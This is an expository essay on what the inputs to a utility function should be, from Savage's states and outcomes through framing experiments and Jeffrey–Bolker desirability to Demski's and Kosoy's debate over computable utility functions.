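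Karni insists on observable outcomes so that people can settle bets on them. But nobody observes a whole state. A patient who has an operation at Johns Hopkins never learns how the same operation would have gone at the Mayo Clinic. People observe only the result of the act performed, which narrows down the states without identifying the true one.

Karni's construction makes the state space S depend on the outcomes, so someone has to list the outcomes first. He can recalculate the states when a new act or outcome is added, but his complaint is about S, and he still takes the domain of u as given.

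Deriving the states also helps with a problem Robert Aumann raised in a letter to Savage in January 1971. A man's wife needs a dangerous operation, and he thinks she has an even chance of surviving it. He can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. He may prefer to bet on her survival, because winning $100 would mean little to him if she died. An observer who applied Savage's method would wrongly conclude that he thinks she is more likely to survive than not. The error arises because her death is both a state of nature and something he cares about.

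Savage admitted that the difficulty was serious, and replied that he could imagine the wife dying "medically" and her husband still getting her back in good health. Karni finds this far-fetched, and treats her survival as an outcome of acts. He adds an imaginary treatment that is certain to save her, and asks the husband to compare the two bets assuming she receives it. The bet on the operation then becomes a bet on how the operation would have gone. Either bet now gives the husband a living wife and an even chance of $100, so he should be indifferent. Karni concedes that nobody could settle the bet on the operation if the imaginary treatment replaced it. The husband's answer would be evidence about a hypothetical choice, a kind of evidence Savage was willing to accept as a compromise between economy and rigour.

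### The price of fuller outcomes

A simpler solution to Aumann's problem is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "$100 and a living wife" and "$100 and widowed" are different inputs to u. The husband's choice then implies nothing strange about his beliefs.

But the more fully an outcome is described, the fewer states it can occur in, and Savage's theory needs every outcome to be available in every state. He gets utilities by comparing constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state, so there must be an act that results in "$100 and a living wife" even in the state where she dies. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, make the same objection to Savage's omelette example, where one constant act makes a good six-egg omelette out of five good eggs and a rotten one. A cook may be able to imagine this, but Savage's theory also requires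 the cook to rank it alongside outcomes that are possible. In another of their examples, a traveller's flight has been cancelled, and no act could produce the outcome "arrived by plane" in that state.

Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts are enough if the agent is not indifferent between them. Their version keeps Savage's other postulates, except the one he used for acts with infinitely many outcomes. It assigns a utility to every *feasible* outcome, and the agent ranks acts with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. An outcome is feasible if some act leads to it in a set of states to which the agent gives nonzero probability. So which outcomes are guaranteed a utility depends on the agent's beliefs about the states. Gaifman and Liu think this version covers any realistic decision, since people choose among finitely many options with finitely many results.

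### When two outcomes are the same

A more basic objection to describing outcomes more fully is that one can do it to excuse any set of preferences. Recall the cook who prefers an omelette to toast, toast to nothing, and nothing to an omelette. No utility function on those three breakfasts represents these preferences. But suppose we include the alternative in the description of each outcome. "Nothing, when the alternative was an omelette" and "nothing, when the alternative was toast" are now different outcomes, and so are the two kinds of omelette and the two kinds of toast. The cook has made three comparisons among six outcomes, and no outcome appears in more than one comparison, so the preferences no longer form a cycle.

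This works for any pattern of behaviour. Let an outcome be a pair (x, M), meaning that the agent gets x from the menu of options M. Define u(x, M) = 1 if the agent picks x from M, and 0 otherwise. Every choice the agent makes then maximises u. If we can always describe outcomes this finely, the claim that an agent maximises utility is consistent with anything the agent could do, so we can't use it to predict choices. If somebody offers the cook all three breakfasts at once, the menu is new, and u is undefined for all three outcomes until the cook chooses.

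Sometimes, though, the option an agent turned down matters. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, a man called Maurice chooses visiting Rome over mountaineering in the Alps, because mountains frighten him. He chooses staying at home over Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses the mountains over staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. This looks like a cycle, but Maurice can explain that staying at home after refusing a mountaineering trip isn't the same as just staying at home.

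Broome used such cases against a view he associated with David Hume. A moderate Humean holds that no single preference is irrational, but that rationality requires preferences to fit together, for example by being transitive. Broome replied that if an agent may distinguish outcomes in any way at all, transitivity places no limit on preferences, so the moderate view would permit any preferences whatever. He concluded that rationality must sometimes require indifference. His rule was that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's three preferences are consistent if cowardice is a reason to prefer one way of staying at home to another. If the cook has no comparable reason to distinguish two ways of going without breakfast, the cook's cycle is irrational.

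This lets transitivity rule out some preferences, but it also makes the domain of the utility function depend on value judgments. Under Broome's rule, nobody can write down X in u : X → ℝ without first deciding which preferences are justified, so X is not a neutral list of possibilities. Two people who disagree about whether cowardice matters will disagree about how many outcomes there are in Maurice's case, as well as what utilities those outcomes have. Broome could accept this, since he was arguing that rationality does limit what one may prefer.

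James Dreier, who is sympathetic to the Humean view, counts outcomes as different when the agent has a preference between them, whether or not anything justifies it. Only a cook who sincerely cares about the forgone toast can appeal to it to escape the charge of having cyclic preferences. This avoids importing anyone else's values, but X now depends on the preferences that u is meant to represent. Choices alone can't provide those preferences either. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between staying at home having refused the Alps and staying at home having refused only Rome, because the offer would change what he was refusing. One would have to ask him which he prefers, and Savage had hoped to do without introspective questions.

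A Humean can also reply that decision theory starts from a description of what matters to the agent and was never meant to test whether that description is right, just as logic shows what follows from premises without showing whether they are true. This answers the charge that transitivity is empty, since it has plenty of content once X is fixed, but the Humean thereby concedes that the theory doesn't fix X.

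### Framing experiments

People sometimes choose differently when only the wording of a choice has changed. Blume and colleagues discuss a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group read that, of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five years. The other group read the same figures as deaths, so that 90 people living through the post-operative period became 10 dying during surgery or that period. Of the people who read about survival, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths.

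Each person saw only one version, so the experiment doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, at least 26% of such people would choose radiation after reading about deaths and surgery after reading about survival. That is too many to ignore when deciding what a utility function takes as input.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had published a similar problem in 1981, about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people preferred the first. When the programmes were described by deaths instead, with 400 people dying under the first and a one-third chance that nobody would die under the second, most people preferred the second. In both versions, each programme saves 200 people on average.

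If outcomes are facts about who lives and who dies, each pair of descriptions refers to a single outcome with a single utility, so no function on such outcomes can represent a person who chooses surgery under one description and radiation under the other. We could include the wording in the outcome, so that "90 live" and "10 die" are separate inputs to u. Broome's rule forbids this unless the wording justifies a preference, and it is hard to see how it could. Dreier's rule would allow it for people who really prefer one of these outcomes to the other, but few patients would say they care about the wording for its own sake.

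The percentages in these experiments fit several explanations, so they don't show that people have preferences over sentences. Some subjects may not have noticed that the two versions were equivalent. Others may have noticed and still found ten deaths on the operating table more frightening than 90 survivals. In the disease problem, some may have thought the descriptions meant different things, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't strictly imply that the other 400 will die. The results do count against assuming that the subjects' outcomes are the same as the experimenter's.

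### Programs before states

Blume and colleagues reverse the usual construction by starting with what a person can be observed to choose and deriving both the states and the outcomes from preferences.

The objects of choice are *programs*, which are instructions written in a simple language. The language contains a finite number of *tests*, which are yes-or-no questions about the world, and a finite number of *primitive choices*, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM". Each primitive choice is a program, and if t is a test and a and b are programs, then "if t then a else b" is also a program. With the single test "it is raining" and the primitive choices "omelette" and "toast", a cook can always have an omelette, always have toast, have an omelette if it is raining and toast otherwise, or do the reverse. Every longer program is equivalent to one of these four.

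The main axiom is *cancellation*. Take two lists of programs of the same length, and suppose that for each possible combination of answers to the tests, both lists call for the same primitive choices, the same number of times. Then the person can't like every program in the first list at least as much as its counterpart in the second while strictly preferring one of them. For example, consider these two lists:

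- omelette; toast
- omelette if raining, else toast; toast if raining, else omelette

Whether or not it rains, the programs in each list produce one omelette and one toast between them. So if the cook likes a guaranteed omelette at least as much as the first mixed program, the cook must like the second mixed program at least as much as guaranteed toast. Cancellation also implies that preferences are transitive.

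Blume and colleagues prove that complete preferences over programs satisfy cancellation exactly when there are states, outcomes, a probability function and a utility function such that the person prefers the program with the higher expected utility. Each state can be a full set of answers to the tests, so n tests require at most 2ⁿ states. If preferences are incomplete, the theorem uses a stronger form of cancellation and a set of probability functions or a set of utility functions. The states may then also have to specify one way of filling in the missing preferences, so the person is uncertain about her own tastes as well as about the world.

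The representation is far from unique. Suppose the cook ranks guaranteed omelette first, then omelette-if-raining, then toast-if-raining, then guaranteed toast. Any probability of rain above one half, whether 0.51 or 0.99, fits this ranking, with any utilities that put omelette above toast. Savage got a unique probability function by requiring preferences over a vast set of acts, most of which nobody could perform. Blume and colleagues also prove a version in which programs include lotteries with known odds. In that version, if preferences are complete and satisfy suitable cancellation and continuity conditions, the expected utilities of programs are unique up to a positive affine transformation.

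The theorem's proof redescribes outcomes, as including the menu does, but the theory still forbids some preferences. The proof begins with a representation in which the value of a choice can depend on the state, then changes the outcomes so that the dependence disappears, as when "$100" became two outcomes for Aumann's husband. Blume and colleagues accept that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense in this setting only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes. However, the programs stay fixed while the outcomes vary, so a cook with cyclic preferences over programs violates cancellation however anyone describes the breakfasts. An experimenter can check this without knowing what states or outcomes the cook has in mind.

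The same freedom lets the theory represent framing. In the surgery experiment, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are separate tests, and nothing in the language links them. If a person sees that they are equivalent, their equivalence is an *axiom* for her, a statement she takes to be true in every state. Cancellation then requires her to be indifferent between programs that differ only in which of the two tests they use. A person without this axiom can have states in which one test is true and the other false, so she can prefer surgery under the first description and radiation under the second and still maximise expected utility.

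The equivalences people recognise depend on what they know. Blume and colleagues suggest that someone who doesn't follow baseball might not realise that a team with a "weak defense" has bad pitching or poor fielding. They also extend their theorems to cover mistakes of reasoning, such as failing to recognise that two complicated formulas are logically equivalent.

This doesn't make framing effects rational, and Blume and colleagues take no position on whether they are. It also doesn't explain why a patient who knows that 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths might still choose differently when the wording changes. If the theorist can decide which axioms the patient has after seeing the choices, framing effects can't count against expected utility. It would be better to ask patients beforehand whether they recognise the equivalence, then check whether those who do are the ones who choose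 consistently.

The approach also lets people with entirely different state spaces trade with each other. One investor may judge Google by its price–earnings ratio and another by astrological tables, and neither may understand the other's tests. They can still trade, because "buy 100 shares of Google" is a primitive choice for both. In Savage's framework, a theorist would have to describe both investors' assets as acts on one common set of states.

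In this theorem the primitive choices are still bare labels. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) replaces these labels with instructions of the form do(φ), which means "make φ true", where φ is a sentence in the same language as the tests. A government deciding whether to raise the minimum wage to $15 compares do(minimum wage = $15) with doing nothing. The first instruction leaves much unspecified, including whether businesses will close. Bjorndahl and Halpern fill in the rest by borrowing from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals. In each state, do(φ) leads to the "closest" state in which φ is true, and the agent's preferences determine which state that is. Two officials can therefore agree that the wage will be $15 but expect different side effects.

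In their version, outcomes are also states. If Ω is the set of states, the utility function has the signature u : Ω → ℝ, and an act is a function from Ω to Ω. Probabilities and utilities then apply to the same set, and one construction produces both that set and the agent's view of what each act would change. Framing can affect the acts as well as the tests. People might react differently to a rule that every citizen must receive at least $15 an hour than to a rule that every business owner must pay at least $15 an hour, even if a theorist regards the two as equivalent.

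Both theorems still take the language as given, as Savage took the states as given. A cook whose language has no word for saucers can't state a preference about washing one, and no construction from that cook's preferences over programs can add saucers to the tests or instructions.

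## Utility over propositions, and how it depends on belief

Savage's cook assigns a utility to each breakfast and uses beliefs about the egg only to evaluate acts. Jeffrey (1965), in *The Logic of Decision*, removed this division by replacing acts, outcomes and states of nature with *propositions*, which are claims that can be true or false. The cook can now assign both a probability and a utility to each of the propositions "The sixth egg is good", "I break the egg into the bowl" and "I eat a six-egg omelette".

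Jeffrey called the utility of a proposition its *desirability*. It measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, so people usually call this Jeffrey–Bolker theory.

### Averaging over the ways a proposition can be true

Suppose A and B are incompatible, meaning that they can't both be true. The desirability of "A or B" is then

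Des(A or B) = [P(A) · Des(A) + P(B) · Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

This is an average of the two desirabilities, weighted by how likely each proposition would be if the agent learned that one of them was true.

"I break the egg into the bowl" can be true in two ways, because the egg may be good (desirability 10) or rotten (desirability 0). Suppose the cook assigns probability 0.9 to the egg being good and 0.5 to using the bowl. The probability of using the bowl with a good egg is then 0.45, and with a rotten egg 0.05. The desirability of using the bowl is (0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.5 = 9. The cook's probability of using the bowl cancels out, so the desirability would still be 9 if that probability were 0.2. But if the probability that the egg is good falls to 0.8, the desirability falls to 8.

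Savage's theory also gives expected utilities of 9 and 8, but u stays fixed. Jeffrey has no separate function for expected utility, so Des itself changes, and its value for "I break the egg into the bowl" falls from 9 to 8.

The values of the breakfasts can change too. Suppose a six-egg omelette has desirability 10.5 if the guest can eat it and 0.5 if the guest is allergic to eggs, and the cook thinks an allergy has probability 0.05. The omelette's desirability is 0.95 × 10.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 10. If the guest then mentions a bad experience with a soufflé, and the cook raises the probability of an allergy to 0.5, the omelette's desirability drops to 5.5, even though the cook's tastes haven't changed.

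One can also use the formula to recover beliefs from desirabilities. If A and B differ in desirability, then

P(A) / P(B) = [Des(A or B) − Des(B)] / [Des(A) − Des(A or B)]

Someone who knew only the cook's desirabilities for the bowl (10 if the egg is good, 0 if it is rotten, and 9 overall) could work out that the cook thinks a good egg is nine times as likely as a rotten one. A full list of an agent's desirabilities therefore contains its beliefs.

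The signature is Des : Π → ℝ, where Π is the set of propositions the agent can consider, except contradictions. Desirability is an average over the ways a proposition can be true, so it is undefined for a contradiction, which can't be true in any way.

### Acts as evidence

In Jeffrey's theory, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of using the bowl depends on how likely the egg is to be good *given that* the cook uses the bowl. The choice of dish is no evidence about the egg, so this probability is the same whichever dish the cook chooses. Sometimes, though, an agent's choice is evidence about something the agent can't influence.

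Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses a case in which you and your twin each choose to act nicely or nastily. If you are both nice, you each get 5, and if you are both nasty, you each get 1. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. You both care only about your own payoff, and you think so much alike that you have, say, a 90% chance of making the same choice. The desirability of acting nicely is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and that of acting nastily is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

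But your choice has no effect on your twin's, and whatever she does, you get more by being nasty. Most people conclude that you should be nasty. Savage's theory gives the same answer if you treat your twin's choice as a state of nature, whose probability is the same whatever you do.

Broome accepts that this may be a good objection to Jeffrey's theory as a guide to decisions, but he defends the theory as a theory of value. If you learned that you were about to act nicely, you would be right to be pleased, since your twin would probably do the same. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) similarly distinguishes a framework for describing an agent's attitudes from a rule for choosing. An agent with utilities over propositions can choose the act with the highest desirability, which is *evidential* decision theory. It can also use a *causal* rule,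 which replaces the conditional probabilities with the probabilities of what each act would bring about. So the twin case is a reason to reject the evidential rule, but not to deny that propositions have utilities.

### Propositions without worlds

Beliefs affect the desirability of "I eat a six-egg omelette" because this proposition leaves many things open. In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz suggests that we can factor beliefs out by looking at *maximally specific* propositions, which would be complete world-states that leave nothing open. Their desirabilities wouldn't average over anything, so we could treat them as an ordinary utility function and calculate every other desirability from it.

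This works only if some propositions are maximally specific. Broome illustrates the difficulty with one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. A swimmer may or may not get cramp, so the value of the swim depends on how likely cramp is. A swimmer with cramp may or may not drown, so the value of swimming and getting cramp depends on how likely drowning is. Broome thinks complete possible worlds are plausible candidates for outcomes whose value doesn't depend on probabilities in this way, but he doesn't want a theory that takes them for granted.

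Bolker's axioms exclude propositions that describe the world completely. They require the propositions to form a *Boolean algebra*, which means that if A and B are in the set, so are "not A" and "A or B". The algebra must also be *atomless*, which means that for any proposition in it other than a contradiction, there is a more specific one that is also not a contradiction. For example, "it is between 20.3 and 20.4 degrees at noon" is more specific than "it is between 20 and 21 degrees at noon", and the range can keep narrowing without ever reaching an exact temperature.

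So however finely Des divides its propositions, their values still depend on its beliefs. Broome thinks this also matters for politics. Some economists want social preferences to respect what people want but not what they believe, since a democracy has no obvious duty to act on its citizens' mistakes about probabilities. They propose aggregating people's preferences over outcomes but not over uncertain prospects. But every proposition in Bolker's algebra is an uncertain prospect, so there are no preferences over outcomes to aggregate.

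An atomless algebra is an assumption that doesn't follow from Jeffrey's averaging formula. The formula works equally well for an agent that distinguishes only six world-states. Whether beliefs affect *all* of an agent's utilities depends on whether the agent could always add another detail to a proposition.

### One set of preferences, several sets of beliefs

*A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) states two theorems. The first gives conditions under which a probability function and a desirability function exist that fit an agent's preferences among propositions. The second describes how much the two functions can vary while still fitting the same preferences.

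The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy two further axioms. *Averaging* requires that if A and B are incompatible and A is better, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. *Impartiality* concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B are equally good, and C is better or worse than both. If "A or C" and "B or C" are equally good, then A and B must be equally probable, because they have the same weight when averaged with C. The axiom requires this test to give the same result for every such C. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that the axiom can be explained only by using the theory it is supposed to support, but he points out that one of Savage's postulates has the same defect.

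Two students waiting for an exam result illustrate what these preferences leave open. Ada thinks a distinction and a fail are equally likely, and a fail would upset her as much as a distinction would please her. Ben thinks a distinction is three times as likely as a fail, but a fail would upset him three times as much as a distinction would please him.

| News | Ada's probability | Ada's desirability | Ben's probability | Ben's desirability |
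|---|---|---|---|---|
| distinction | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| distinction or pass | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 2/7 |
| pass | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| distinction or fail | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| pass or fail | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 |
| fail | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |

Ada and Ben rank all propositions in the same order, including ties, so you can't tell from their rankings alone which of them is the optimist.

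Ben's numbers come from Ada's by a simple recipe. His probability for each proposition is hers multiplied by (1 + Des/2), and his desirability is hers divided by the same amount. Bolker's uniqueness theorem covers all such recipes. A second pair of functions fits the same preferences exactly when

Des′ = (a · Des + b) / (c · Des + d) and P′ = P · (c · Des + d)

for some constants with ad − bc > 0 that make the new probabilities positive and give a total of 1. If c is zero, the probabilities stay the same and the utilities change only in zero and unit, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If c is not zero, the probabilities change too. Samet and Schmeidler similarly describe the whole family of probability–utility pairs that fit a given desirability relation.

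A gamble could tell the students apart. If somebody offered them a distinction on heads and a fail on tails, Ada would think the offer exactly as good as a pass, while Ben would much prefer the pass. But a coin toss can't determine an exam result. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it doesn't require agents to imagine such gambles.

Considering the proposition "the coin lands heads and I get a distinction, or it lands tails and I fail" doesn't help the students. Ben thinks that if it is true, he has got a distinction with probability 3/4. This makes up for his greater fear of failing, so he finds the proposition exactly as good as a pass, as Ada does. In Jeffrey's theory, each result keeps the probability that the agent already gives it, whereas the odds in a gamble are set from outside.

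The freedom disappears if the desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Ben's probabilities are positive because all of Ada's desirabilities are above −2. If hers went down without limit, multiplying by (1 + Des/2) would make some of his probabilities negative. If they also went up without limit, a negative value of c would make some probabilities negative too, so c would have to be zero. Broome notes that nobody has given an intuitive description of the preferences with this feature, so it is hard to say whether any real agent has them.

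Abram Demski illustrates this freedom in *Probability is real and value is complex*, which credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant. He plots each proposition as an arrow, with its probability on the horizontal axis and its probability times its desirability on the vertical axis. The arrow's slope is the proposition's desirability, and one can add the arrows of incompatible propositions end to end. Rotating all the arrows together a little changes every slope but keeps the slopes in the same order.

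Oddly, the rotation can turn an agent's choice into evidence about the world. Demski imagines a traveller at a fork who may be in either of two equally likely worlds. In "Left World" the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In "Right World" the right path leads to a pleasant village (+0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The traveller should go left, which has a desirability of 0.25, against −0.25 for going right. After a rotation of 30 degrees, going left is still better, but the probability of Left World is about 25% given that the traveller goes left and about 69% given that the traveller goes right.

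A commenter asked how an action could become correlated with a hidden fact. Demski agreed that this was weird, but replied that it followed from the axioms and that theories like Savage's were "cheating" by ruling it out. Most travellers, though, would be sure that their choice of path told them nothing about the city. If we count that judgement as evidence about the traveller's mind, it rules out the rotation, because any nonzero c makes the path and the world dependent. Herrmann and colleagues also mention that taking comparative judgements of probability as basic can make the representation unique. A commenter on their post proposed going further by skipping Bolker's derivation, taking the agent's probabilities and desirabilities as given, and imposing the averaging formula as an axiom. The beliefs inside Des would then be a fact about the agent rather than inferred from its preferences.

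### When utility depends on the state of nature

Savage's axioms guarantee a single probability function, which would avoid this problem, but only if the utility of an outcome is the same in every state of nature. This condition fails for the husband in Aumann's example, who would get little from $100 if his wife died. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that there is a difficulty even for agents who satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

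One cook thinks the egg is as likely to be good as rotten and has the utilities from the original omelette table. A second cook thinks the egg is good with probability 2/3, and has utilities that are 0.75 times the first cook's if the egg is good and 1.5 times if it is rotten.

| Act | First cook: good (1/2), rotten (1/2) | Second cook: good (2/3), rotten (1/3) | Expected utility for both |
|---|---|---|---|
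| Break into bowl | 10, 0 | 7.5, 0 | 5 |
| Break into saucer | 9, 7 | 6.75, 10.5 | 8 |
| Throw away | 7.5, 8 | 5.625, 12 | 7.75 |

The two cooks agree about these three acts, and about all the other functions from states to outcomes, because 2/3 × 0.75 and 1/3 × 1.5 both equal 1/2. The same thing works with any probabilities Q, as long as none of them is zero. For each state s,

P(s) · u(f(s)) = Q(s) · [P(s) / Q(s)] · u(f(s))

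so a cook with probabilities Q, whose utilities in state s are P(s)/Q(s) times those of the first cook, has the same expected utilities. Choices among acts determine the products of probability and utility, but not how to divide each product into its two factors.

Baccelli retells an example in which the division depends on a choice of currency. Suppose a dollar is worth one crown if an event E happens and half a crown if it doesn't. An agent who values money in proportion to its amount is indifferent between receiving a dollar if E happens and receiving a dollar if it doesn't. An observer who counts in dollars concludes that E has probability 1/2. An observer who counts in crowns sees that the agent is indifferent between one crown if E happens and half a crown if it doesn't, and concludes that E has probability 1/3. Each observer has assumed that one unit of their own currency has the same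 utility in both cases, and the agent's choices can't show which is right.

A commenter on Demski's post about rotation gave an example from finance. Traders price derivatives with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which give extra weight to bad times and let them treat a dollar as equally valuable in every state. An investor's behaviour fits this description as well as it fits the investor's real beliefs combined with a greater need for money in bad times.

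Economists have proposed several ways to find out what agents believe, such as asking them or observing agents who can influence the states. A cook who cares more about breakfast when the egg is rotten has different reasons to spend effort on keeping eggs fresh than one who doesn't. Baccelli argues that, under certain assumptions, choices can also reveal the beliefs of agents who don't maximise expected utility and have no influence over the states. According to him, the standard view is that choices reveal beliefs only when agents can influence the states.

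Savage's assumption that utility doesn't vary with the state is thus partly a convention, as Karni has called it. If utilities only summarise choices, the two cooks are the same cook described in two ways, but if utilities describe a mind, one description may be right and the other wrong. Elliott argues in the draft *Realism and representations in decision theory* that representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent, and applies the point to state-dependent utility. On that view, Savage can keep beliefs out of u, but he needs evidence beyond the agent's choices to know that he has done so correctly.

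### Demski's case against reductive utility

Jeffrey's theory also gives a different answer to the question of where the inputs to a utility function come from. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses it to attack a view he calls *reductive utility*, which he had met mostly in conversation. The view has three tenets:

- The possible worlds that an agent has beliefs about are, more or less, the possible physical configurations of the universe.
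- A utility function on these worlds represents a rational agent's preferences.
- A computer program could calculate this function.

Demski objects that the tenet about physical worlds starts from the universe, while an agent has to start from what it can think about. The agent infers both chairs and quarks from experience, and has no reason to treat propositions about quarks as more basic. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory requires only the propositions, not an underlying set of worlds, let alone a physical description of each one.

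If utility is a function of worlds, and a world is described by a list of particle positions, then the utility function of an agent that cares about beauty has to include some way of detecting beauty from particle positions. An agent that knew every physical fact would also have no uncertainty left about how good the world is, so any moral facts must follow from the physical ones. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent can assign a desirability directly to "there is a beautiful garden here". This value has to agree with the values of the more specific propositions it covers, but the agent needn't calculate it from them. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

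The last tenet is about computability. A world may take infinitely many bits to describe, so a program can't read the whole description. The function u is *computable* if a program can, for any margin of error, read some finite part of the description, print a number within that margin of the right answer, and stop. A computable function therefore can't depend much on details that come after the part the program reads.

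Demski gives an example of a simple preference that breaks this rule. An agent can press a button on any day. It gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. We can write a history as a string such as 000100…, with a 1 for the day the agent presses the button.

No program can compute u from the full history, even to within 1. Suppose one could. Given an endless string of zeros, it would have to stop after reading, say, a thousand days and print a number within 1 of −10. If the agent instead presses the button on day 1,001, the program reads the same thousand zeros and prints the same number, but the correct utility is 10.

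The agent can still estimate how well things are going. Demski describes an agent that assigns some probability to pressing on each day and some to never pressing. For illustration, suppose it assigns 1/2 to never pressing and 1/2^(t+1) to pressing on day t, so 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second and so on. Each day without a press rules out one way of getting 10, and the agent updates its probabilities.

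| Days without a press | Probability of never pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 4/5 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 8/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1024/1025 | −9.98 |

After one day without a press, for example, the remaining chance of a press is 1/4 and the chance of never pressing is 1/2, so the updated probability of never pressing is 1/2 out of 3/4, or 2/3. A program can calculate every number in the table, and also that pressing the button is worth 10, so the agent should press it at once.

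The trouble with u comes partly from the choice of domain. If the only inputs were "the agent presses the button at some time" and "the agent never presses it", u would have two values and a very short program could compute it. But the agent observes one day at a time, so it could never confirm the second input, however many days passed without a press. The difficulty would then lie in assigning probabilities to the inputs rather than in computing their utilities.

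Demski later admitted that he had combined three separate points into a "false dichotomy". One can assign beliefs to propositions without assigning utilities to them, and one can accept a utility function on worlds without requiring it to be computable, so the button example refutes only the combined view.

### Kosoy's objections

In her review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy questions one of Demski's two problems but accepts the other, agreeing that it is a serious mistake to define preferences on the microscopic states of physics, since an agent's theory of physics will change. But she thinks Jeffrey–Bolker theory offers at best a hint of a solution, because a full solution would specify the language of the propositions, explain how observations change their desirabilities, and prove that an agent following the theory does well. She also thinks one can solve the problem without giving up utility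 functions, and offers her own infra-Bayesian physicalism as an example.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to agents that refine their values as well as their factual beliefs. It proves a theorem about the value of such refinement, modelled on the known result about the value of information. This makes the framework more useful for an agent that is still working out what it wants, but doesn't supply the language that Kosoy asked for.

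Kosoy is also not convinced that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the computable case thoroughly before generalising. A variant of the button example gives a reason for caution. If pressing on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, then pressing on day 1 is worth 9 and pressing on day 2 is worth 9.5. Waiting one more day is always better, but waiting forever is still worth −10, so no plan is best. Demski acknowledges that when waiting has some benefit, even the kind of agent he favours could put off the press forever while still believing it would press eventually.

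Her most specific objection is that Demski chose convenient probabilities. Suppose somebody picks a program by flipping a coin for each bit, and the agent presses the button on day n if and only if the program stops after n steps. One can calculate the probability of any finite record of presses by running enough programs for enough steps. But the probability that the agent *ever* presses the button is the probability that a random program eventually stops. No program can calculate this number, called Chaitin's constant or Ω, to arbitrary accuracy. The expected utility at the start is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, which is as uncomputable as u.

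Moving utility from worlds to propositions therefore makes it computable for some sets of beliefs and not for others. Demski's table is still a case where it helps. For harder cases he relies on *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It doesn't require exact values, but aims for estimates that no feasible betting strategy can exploit without limit. An agent using it could keep revising a provisional estimate of Ω. Demski says that such an agent needs no utility function, only an uncertain quantity that it keeps estimating. Kosoy thinks Demski hasn't shown that this works, and Demski only sketches it in the post.

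### Richness and austerity

Herrmann and colleagues arrive at Jeffrey–Bolker theory from a different starting point. They want to describe an agent that is part of the world it thinks about, and they propose two conditions on the set of things the agent considers. *Richness* requires the set to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about itself, such as "I will pick up the pen". *Austerity* requires the set to include only what the agent thinks is possible.

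Savage's theory has two problems. The cook in his example assigns probabilities to the state of the egg but not to "I will use the saucer", because acts are not states. The cook also has to rank impossible acts, such as Herrmann and colleagues' example of an act that results in nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. In a Boolean algebra of propositions, propositions about acts can have probabilities just as propositions about eggs can, and the algebra doesn't have to include causal connections that the agent thinks impossible.

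One commenter replied that Savage's theory can be rich if we stretch his terms. An "act" could be anything the agent ranks, and a "state" could be anything that combines with an act to fix an outcome, including facts about the agent. But this makes austerity harder to achieve, because if a state includes the fact that the cook uses the saucer, Savage still requires the act of using the bowl to have an outcome in that state. The same commenter suspected that Jeffrey and Bolker only move the burden, because an agent has to supply a structured set of propositions before it can state a preference.

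Another reply concerned events with probability zero. A physical constant might be any real number in some range. Each exact value has probability zero, yet one of them is correct, so an agent that leaves out everything with probability zero seems to leave out the truth. Bolker's algebra has propositions only about ranges, not exact values, and every range in it has positive probability. The agent can narrow the range as far as it likes. But this answer works only if the agent never needs to consider that the constant has some exact value.

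Austerity also makes it difficult to think about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an agent enters room A, finds nothing, and learns that room B contained $100. It is now certain that it didn't enter room B, so it can no longer evaluate "I enter room B". Herrmann and colleagues suggest that "I should have chosen B" is often a lesson about the next pair of rooms, which the agent can still learn under austerity. They concede that not every such thought can be reinterpreted this way.

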